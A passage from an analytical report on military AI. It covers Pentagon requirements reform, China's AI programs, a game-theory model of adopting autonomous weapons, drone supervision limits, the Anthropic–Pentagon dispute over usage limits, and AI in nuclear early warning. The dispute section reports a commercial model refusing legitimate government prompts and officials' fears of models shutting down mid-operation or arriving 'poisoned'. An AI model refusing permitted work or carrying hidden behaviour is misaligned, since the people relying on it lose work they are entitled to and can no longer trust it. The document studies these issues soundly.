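5. If not, the service wrote a requirement, and a council of senior officers from all the services validated it.

The result depends heavily on the second step. Suppose planners expect 300 enemy ships and existing missiles can stop 200, leaving a gap of 100. If there are actually 270 ships, the real gap is 70, so the planners overestimated the enemy by about 10% but the gap by more than 40%. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead, but by then it had decided to build many more missiles.

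In August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy Steve Feinberg ordered an end to JCIDS. The services now validate most of their own requirements. Each year, the joint council ranks the "key operational problems" facing the whole force, and a new board allocates money to the top ones. Another new body brings in companies early and runs experiments. The Pentagon also planned a reserve fund so that promising results wouldn't have to wait for the next budget.

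The reform corrects a fault in the old process, under which officers could spend years perfecting a document about a drone that was obsolete by the time they finished. Starting with a problem also leaves room for a cheaper answer, such as sea mines instead of drones. But officers cannot learn how many ships the enemy has by ranking problems, so the reform does little to make the estimates more accurate.

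It also gives up a chance to catch problems that no single service is responsible for fixing. In 2003, for example, Patriot batteries and other American air defenses did not share a common picture of the airspace. The joint council existed then and did not prevent this, so the lost safeguard may have been weak. But with thousands of drones from several services in the same airspace, somebody will have to make sure they can recognize one another.

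### What China says it wants

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernization as three overlapping stages. *Mechanization* gave it tanks, ships and aircraft, and *informatization* connected them through networks. *Intelligentization* adds AI to sensors, weapons and command. China's 2019 defense white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

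China's investment was partly a response to the United States. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the PLA, found that its strategists had studied the Third Offset closely and feared that it would open a generational gap between the two forces. This fear grew after Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, because some officers took the victory as a sign that a machine could outthink a commander. The Third Offset was meant to give the United States a lead, but it helped persuade China to invest in the same technology, though China had its own reasons to develop AI and would probably have done so anyway.

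Purchasing records give a better idea of what the PLA is actually doing. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET searched tens of thousands of the PLA's public procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and others covered surveillance, maintenance, electronic warfare and training. The researchers estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

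That estimate is useful, but it leaves out secret contracts, which probably include the most important weapons, and some products labelled "intelligent" may be ordinary software. It is also six years old. A later CSET study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou covered 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Companies and universities outside the traditional state arms industry won many of the contracts. Reuters reported in 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy.

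China's $1.6 billion and America's $54.6 billion cannot be meaningfully compared. The Chinese figure is a researcher's estimate of AI contracts, while the American one is a funding request that includes shipping containers and base defenses, most of which Congress has not granted.

### Who commands in Chinese military writing

Chinese military authors generally want people to stay in command. Mao wrote in 1938 that weapons matter in war but "it is people, not things, that are decisive", and PLA writers on AI still use the idea. They often describe people setting the aim and the plan while machines carry out the details. This means a human decides on the operation as a whole, but it leaves open whether anyone approves each strike.

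The party has its own reason for caution, because it insists on absolute control over the army. It may distrust a machine that makes its own decisions, as it would an independent-minded general. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at China's National Defense University had built an AI "commander" that directed simulated wars without human help, and had confined it to the laboratory. The experiment can be read as evidence of restraint or of the PLA's interest in what such a commander could do.

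Some Chinese predictions were much bolder. According to the American analyst Gregory Allen, Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms company Norinco, predicted in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Norinco hoped to sell such weapons. As of late 2026, the war in Ukraine has produced tests of them and a few reported deaths, so Zeng's date was too early.

The PLA has doubts about its own people, too. Its newspapers have complained for years of "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected many such criticisms. China last fought a major war in 1979, so almost none of its serving officers have commanded in one.

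Using AI to compensate for weak officers would be risky. Software can propose a plan to an officer who would struggle to write one, but an officer who can't judge a situation is also badly placed to notice that the software has misjudged it. If the PLA used AI this way, the officers who most needed the software would also be the least able to oversee it.

Chinese experts see a second weakness in their data. Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI, published from 2017 to 2022, and found concerns about scarce and poor-quality data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders couldn't trust. China's military has not fought a war for decades, so it has few recordings of real combat to train a model on. Footage from exercises, where both sides usually know the plan in advance, cannot easily replace the millions of labeled battlefield images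 that Ukraine has.

These articles are good evidence of what worries Chinese specialists, but weaker evidence of policy. Some authors may exaggerate a problem to win research money, and American experts publish similar complaints about the Pentagon's data. The table separates what Chinese sources state openly from what outsiders have worked out.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China wants intelligent, uncrewed forces | White paper and Xi's speech | Stated openly |
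| The PLA buys AI for vehicles, surveillance and command | Public contracts | Documented for unclassified purchases |
| It spent more than $1.6 billion a year around 2020 | A sample of public contracts | Inferred |
| People will approve each strike | General articles about human command | Not established |
| AI is meant to make up for weak officers | The PLA's criticism of its officers, read alongside its AI plans | Inferred |
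| American programs sped up China's investment | Chinese studies of the Third Offset | Inferred, and probably true in part |

China has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't check its practice against a detailed rule. Its position in treaty talks gives them little more to check against, because it would ban only a very narrowly defined set of weapons.

### A game between two states

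A simple game shows how two governments can each respond sensibly to the other and still arrive at a result that neither wants.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to adopt a new autonomous weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one adopts, it gains an advantage and gets 4 minus *c*, where *c* is the harm it expects from accidents, while its rival gets 1. If both adopt, neither has an advantage, and each gets 2 minus *c*. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

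| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| **A adopts** | 4 − *c*, 1 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

State A doesn't know what B will do, so it considers both possibilities. If B holds back, A does better by adopting when 4 − *c* is greater than 3, which means *c* is below 1. If B adopts, A does better by adopting when 2 − *c* is greater than 1, which is the same condition. So adopting is A's better choice, whatever B does, if and only if *c* is below 1. B faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion.

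Both therefore adopt, and each gets 2 − *c*. This is at most 2, since *c*, the loss from accidents, can't be negative. If both had held back, each would have got 3. With *c* at 0.5, each gets 1.5, half the value of mutual restraint. Game theorists call this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*.

If *c* is above 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. But the worst result comes when *c* is just below 1. At 0.9, both states still adopt, and each gets 1.1, hardly more than if it had let its rival adopt alone. More dangerous weapons discourage adoption only if they raise *c* above 1.

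A government decides whether to adopt a weapon based on the accidents it expects, and its expectations may be wrong. If both governments believe that *c* is 0.5 and it is really 1.5, both adopt and each gets a payoff of 0.5. Honest testing would have kept them out of the race. Governments also tend to count their own losses and overlook other people's. If an autonomous weapon's accidents do 0.5 of harm to its owner and another 2 to foreign civilians, the owner will still adopt it.

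### What the game leaves out

The largest omission is that states make this choice repeatedly and can respond to each other. Suppose each state holds back until the other adopts, and then adopts forever. A state that adopts first gets 4 − *c* in that round and 2 − *c* in every later round. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, restraint is at least as good as adopting first when *d* is (1 − *c*)/2 or more. When *c* is 0.5, this threshold is only 0.25, so two governments that care even moderately about the future could keep a bargain.

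They could do so only if each could see what the other was doing. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (1 − *c*)/2. With *d* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5, the bargain holds with a delay of six rounds but not seven. Satellites can count missile silos, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single line of software. A limit on the number of drones, or on where they operate, would therefore be easier to verify than a promise about human control.

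A lead also loses its value when the rival copies it. Suppose only the adopter has the technology for a share *s* of the period that matters, and then the rival catches up. The adopter's average payoff is *s*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)(2 − *c*), or 2 + 2*s* − *c*. This beats the 3 from mutual restraint only if *s* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2. With *c* at 0.5, the lead has to last more than three quarters of the period. If the period is ten years and the rival catches up in three, the state would have done better not to start, provided the rival would also have held back.

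Fast copying also makes being second less frightening. A state that can catch up in three years doesn't have to match every purchase its rival announces and can learn from the rival's accidents first. That argument fails if a war might start during those three years. American planners worry about this because, according to US intelligence, Xi has told the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027.

A more basic objection is that the payoffs assume both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, which may be false for the United States. If neither side had autonomous drones, China would still have more ships and missiles near Taiwan. An American planner might therefore value mutual restraint at 1 rather than 3 and choose to adopt autonomous drones even without fearing China's. A deal on restraint would then have to cover ships and missiles too, which would make it much harder to reach.

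Buying drones and letting them pick their own targets are separate decisions. A state can buy thousands of drones and still have a person pick every target, as Ukraine mostly does. The game fits the decision to remove that person better than the decision to buy drones.

### How one operator can supervise many drones

A large fleet of drones helps only if the United States has enough people to control it. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, called the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out*. If a robot works alone for time *N* and then needs a person's attention for time *I*, fan-out is 1 + *N*/*I*. The times in the table are invented, but they show how fan-out grows as the person decides less about each drone.

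| What the operator does | Attention per drone | Time between demands | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies it by hand | Constant | None | 1 |
| Finds a target, then lets software finish the attack | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 |
| Approves or rejects each target the software finds | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 21 |
| Sets an area and a type of target for a group | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 181 |

The formula assumes that drones need the operator's attention one at a time, but in battle several would often need it at once. If 20 drones find a convoy in the same minute and the operator needs 30 seconds for each, the last approval comes ten minutes later, by which time a truck moving at 64 kilometers per hour has gone more than 10 kilometers. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed that this waiting time makes the formula too optimistic.

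A commander could add operators, accept missed targets or put the operator on the loop, which means the drones attack unless the operator stops them. If each drone waits 20 seconds before attacking and checking a target properly takes ten seconds, the operator can check only two when all 20 drones find targets at once. The other 18 attacks go ahead unchecked, though the system nominally has a human supervisor.

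Experiments support a high fan-out for some tasks. In trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised more than 100 air and ground robots in a mock town. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues found that the work overloaded the supervisor only a small part of the time. But nobody had to judge whether each of 100 targets was lawful. The supervisor ordered groups of robots to do things such as surround or search a building, and the software worked out which robot went where.

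The Pentagon's budget request points in the same direction, since its $4.5 billion for shared software covers "intent-based tasking", in which a person states the aim and the software assigns the work. This is sensible for scouting, carrying supplies or jamming radars, but in attacks it could lead people to judge the instructions for a whole group of drones rather than each target. An operator could still supervise a hundred drones and approve their strikes if most of them only searched and a few at a time were allowed to attack. The commander could then limit the number of simultaneous attacks according to how many qualified people were available.

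### Has the spending bought a lead?

So far, American spending on drones has not produced a lasting lead. Much of the money has appeared only in budget requests, and Replicator missed its target. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, when the whole American program was trying to reach a few thousand. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the drones the Pentagon needs must cross long stretches of ocean, while most of Ukraine's fly a few kilometers.

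China is also strongest in cheap hardware. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the batteries, motors and magnets inside them. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. The Pentagon's reconciliation request includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, almost three times the $16.9 billion for buying the drones themselves. The United States would have to invest in filling this supply gap before it could field more drones than China.

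More advanced aircraft may not give the United States a long lead. Two American prototypes of uncrewed jets designed to fly beside crewed fighters made their first flights in August and October 2025. In September, China displayed several large uncrewed jets at a military parade in Beijing. A parade can't show whether an aircraft works, and the American software may be much better, but China had plainly started developing its own jets before the United States finished.

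The United States has a better chance of keeping a lead in how its forces organize and train than in equipment that China can copy. In an earlier book on how military innovations spread, Horowitz argued that rivals are slower to adopt innovations that require them to reorganize than ones they can buy. American forces have recent combat experience, years of practice with Maven and officers who are used to making decisions without asking permission. A force that can update its drones' software every week and retrain its crews to match would be hard for the PLA to imitate, given what the PLA writes about its own officers. Hegseth seemed to accept this at Quantico when he said Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

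The budget only partly follows that reasoning. Software and people would get $8.8 billion, about 16% of the drone request, and all of it depends on the reconciliation bill. If Congress approves only a fraction of the money, the Pentagon will have to choose between more drones and more people trained to use them. Drones are easier to count and display, but trained people would be harder for China to match and could tell when a drone had picked the wrong target.

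## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may set limits on use

The Pentagon buys its most capable language models from a handful of private companies. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it would decide how to use what it bought, within the law. It then declared Anthropic a security risk and spent about seven months removing Claude from its systems.

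The fullest public record of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. Neither side disputed most of the facts in it, so its chronology is useful even to readers who reject her conclusions.

### From security clearance to ban

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026 the usage policy for the military allowed some uses that the ordinary policy did not, including offensive cyber operations.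 Throughout this period, the military policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand official policy in the same memo in which he declared "speed wins". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, as Defense One (2026) reported.

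Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By the company's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called its concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

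Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in the Pentagon's systems.

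Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they never closed the deal.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| Measure | Effect | Result in court |
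|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal agencies stop using Claude | Lin blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | No military contractor may do business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it; the government conceded that no statute supported it |
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Lin struck it down |
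| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon purchases it covers | The appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

Lin's reasoning depended on the word "adversary" in the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that argues openly about a contract. She also found the evidence weak. The whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael, who was negotiating with the company. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its speech.

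The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they declined to suspend the second designation during a war, although they wrote in their order that Anthropic's refusal had prompted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

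Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The rulings differ on the government's motives, but both can stand because they apply different statutes. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military, but the Pentagon's own exclusion remains. Even a complete victory would only make Anthropic eligible again, because Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

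### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it turned out that the company couldn't. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

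So most of the usual ways to limit a customer work poorly here:

| Method | What it can do | What it can't do on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid a use and give the supplier grounds to complain or leave | Detect or stop a breach |
| Training | Make the model refuse some requests wherever it runs | Tell what happens to an answer afterwards |
| Filters | Flag or block requests on the public service | On Claude Gov, a monitor scores the risk of prompts, but it can't block them and Anthropic can't see the scores |
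| Engineers on site | Notice a misuse and object to it | See work they have no access to, or stay if the customer sends them away |
| Withholding the next model | Leave the customer with an aging version | Take back the one already delivered |

Suppose an analyst asks a model which of 50 vehicles in a set of images is most likely to be a missile launcher, studies the answer, and passes it to a commander. A year later, a programmer connects the same request to a drone that attacks whichever vehicle the model picks. The model receives the same request both times. Training the model to refuse it would also stop the analyst from using it, as would a filter that reads only the prompt. Only the contract distinguishes the two uses, and Anthropic would have no technical way to learn that the second one existed.

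Refusals trained into a model remain when it moves to a classified network, and they can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. But the episode makes Katsas's fear more plausible than Lin's findings alone suggest, because a model can stop working at a bad moment even if nobody can switch it off remotely.

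Testing reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a trial can easily miss a rare refusal, just as it can miss a weapon's rare errors. The same would be true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

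### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. But it said publicly that the agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, with safety software it controlled and its own security-cleared engineers involved.

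This sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for, but it differs in who sets the limit. OpenAI's published wording on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it (a rewrite was due in September). Such a clause holds the Pentagon to whatever rules it has at the time, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay the same if the rules changed.

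In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his view should carry somewhat less weight. Software that the supplier runs in the cloud could at least block a request, which nothing on Claude Gov can do, though it would still have difficulty with the 50 vehicles.

The Pentagon had already brought Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's January order covers any AI contract the Pentagon signs, so Google and xAI presumably also had to accept "any lawful use". By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

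That month Trump extended the pressure to suppliers in general. His memorandum NSPM-11 directs the defense secretary and the heads of intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, notes that these officials may end the contracts for default or simply for convenience, and that NSPM-11 rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

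The word "repeatedly" should protect a company that objects once. But a supplier can't easily tell how many objections make a pattern, or whether refusing a clause during negotiations counts as conduct, so the cautious course is to raise fewer objections.

### The government's case: commanders answer for the decision

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and a court-martial can try an officer, but neither can hold Amodei accountable. In NSPM-11, the White House makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties when they use AI. They can reasonably want the authority that goes with that responsibility, and object when a company restricts uses that Congress has left legal.

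Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An emergency may not leave time for a call. A Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to identify an incoming object. If a force has built its defenses around a model and needs a company's permission to use it in an emergency, an enemy can exploit that gap in its capability, however good the model is. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But granting exceptions by telephone is a kind of approval role, and the Pentagon had good reason to refuse it.

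The government also worried, according to Lawfare, that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce a private view of morality. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

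These are good reasons to insist on "any lawful use" and to buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses. They don't explain why a contractor that builds ships should have been forbidden to use Claude for its payroll. Anthropic's two limits were in writing, and the Pentagon had worked under them for about two years without calling them a security risk. The government's other dealings with the company are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

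Lin saw another contradiction. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. That point is weaker, because a supplier can do more harm to a military that depends on it.

### Anthropic's case: unreliable models and outdated law

Anthropic defended the limit on weapons mainly as an engineering judgment. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and did not mean to second-guess military expertise. Similarly, an aircraft maker can forbid its customers to fly above a certain speed without claiming a veto over air strategy.

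The Pentagon could reply that it has its own process for judging reliability. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon built around Claude would need realistic testing and normally two senior reviews, and officials who had read the results would know more about that weapon than Anthropic did. This reply is less convincing because the Pentagon proposed cutting its operational test office's budget by two-thirds. But a limit based on reliability should lapse when reliability improves. Models change within months, and Anthropic's position would have been stronger if it had named the test results that would lead it to lift the restriction.

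The argument about surveillance is different because Anthropic fears that the model would work. Amodei thought AI makes possible a kind of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an analyst needs a day to assemble one person's movements, purchases and contacts from records the government may lawfully hold. Doing this for a million people would take 4,000 analysts working for a year. If a model needs one minute per person, a thousand copies would finish in about 17 hours. The law might permit each search, since the cost of labor had protected people's privacy in practice and lawmakers never had to consider a million searches at once.

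NSPM-11 does little about this. It bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban doesn't cover surveillance that is authorized and lawful. Liang found that the Senate committee's defense bill is less specific on domestic surveillance than several proposals from individual Democratic senators.

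The government's best answer is that Congress should fix the law if it is out of date. Anthropic's case for this limit was not purely technical, since it told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". A company's values are a poor substitute for a statute, because nobody can vote on them and the next chief executive may hold different ones. But Congress hasn't acted, and until it does, Anthropic is in effect declining to sell a particular service, which businesses are normally free to do.

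Both of Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Anthropic had always accepted software that recommends targets to a person, however briefly the person looks at them. The public dispute over AI and human control therefore barely addressed the uses that are already common.

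### Seven months to change a supplier

Trump's order allowed six months to remove Claude, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, or until September 1. The offices missed that deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 11 officials still planned to finish moving classified work by October. The Pentagon stated, apparently later in September, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a reprint of a BBC report from October 5, reports that the Pentagon had to move Maven to other models. The Korean news site iNews24 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

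Seven months is quick by Pentagon standards, and nothing public suggests that the switch caused operations to fail. This is some evidence that the military can manage without any particular model. But the military had unusual advantages. Three rivals had models ready, the old model kept running throughout, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. If a supplier went bankrupt, the military might be left with a working copy of its model and nobody to maintain it.

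A replacement model also makes different mistakes, so an analyst who has learned over a year that the old one confuses fuel trucks with launchers has to start again. The Pentagon made its staff do this during a war. It could reduce the disruption by keeping a second model tested and in regular use on part of the work. It would then pay twice for some of the same capability, much like keeping planners who can still build a target file by hand.

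The Pentagon lost access to Claude but kept the freedom that Anthropic had tried to withhold, because competitors accepted the clause. A second supplier wouldn't have preserved Anthropic's limits. One company can prevent a particular military use of its own product, and perhaps delay that use overall. Preventing it altogether would require every capable supplier to set the same limit, or Congress to write that limit into law.

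The dispute may also make it harder for the Pentagon to find out what is wrong with the models it buys. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it about them. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. The people who build a model are often the first to learn where it fails, and other suppliers that saw what happened to Anthropic may prefer that their staff not report those failures to the customer in writing.

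## Nuclear weapons: a decision that some states have promised to keep human

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, have promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States has therefore ruled out one use of AI itself, although the Pentagon would not let Anthropic rule out any lawful use of its models. The decision to use nuclear weapons comes after detecting an attack, checking the evidence and preparing a response. Software already does some of this earlier work, and AI could do much more of it.

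### Where AI could enter nuclear command

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between continents, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. After officers have detected the launch and briefed the president, the president may have only a few minutes to decide. AI could save time or improve the information at five points in this process.

| Part of nuclear command | Gap AI could fill | How it could go wrong |
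|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Telling a real launch from clouds, tests and faulty sensors within minutes | It has no real nuclear attack to learn from |
| Communications | Finding a working route when an enemy jams or destroys links | It could block a genuine order or accept a forged one |
| Planning and maintenance | Updating attack plans; predicting which parts will fail | A wrong assumption could enter the plans long before a crisis |
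| Advice to leaders | Summarizing reports and comparing responses faster than staff can | It could omit an option or present a guess as a fact |
| Launch | Retaliating after an attack has killed the leaders | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) identifies opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance. Maintenance is the easiest place to start, because engineers can inspect a part before they replace it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernizing American nuclear command and early warning would cost more than $70 billion over ten years, but no published figure shows how much of that would go to AI.

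### What Stanislav Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more, and the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations with Washington were at their worst in years, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

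Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines. He later said he had been only about 50% sure the alarm was false.

Petrov had no authority to launch, and the radars might have exposed the error before his superiors acted, so popular accounts that credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war may overstate his role. But he did consider why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the computer could not do that.

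Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when a training program got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command. The screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, which is what he would have expected a real attack to look like. Officers found the mistake by directly checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

Independent sensors are therefore a better safeguard than one officer's intuition. Suppose satellites and radars each produce ten false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the two systems fail for unrelated reasons, their false alarms will overlap about once in 260 years (10 × 10 × 20 minutes, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, is about 0.0038 overlaps a year). If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, their false alarms will overlap about once in ten years.

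AI that merges the two sets of data before anyone sees them could be such a shared cause. But AI might also have recognized the reflected sunlight in 1983, if engineers had trained it on enough images of clouds. An early-warning center could get that benefit and keep its safeguard by running separate software on each sensor and showing officers both results.

### Why a state might automate retaliation anyway

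Sixteen months after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they could order retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in the program for his book *The Dead Hand*, describes roughly these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
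2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military leadership.
4. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leaders, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to act, they launched rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

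Perimeter thus kept a human in the loop, although only a fairly junior officer cut off from all superiors. Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a version without the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't tell whether its design has changed.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, considered it a safeguard because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow can wait out a doubtful alarm instead of launching at once. This is a good argument for a system that launches only after actual explosions, but it would not justify one that launches on a warning, since the Soviet warning system had just reported clouds as missiles.

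A state might also automate to make its threats more believable. A rival may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war, but fear can't stop a machine from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective for this reason, and their earlier survey experiments suggested that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Such automation would be a gap-creating investment, but it works only if the rival knows about the system. Moscow gained no bargaining power from Perimeter during the Cold War because it kept the system secret. When former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Trump in 2025, Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

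### What states have promised

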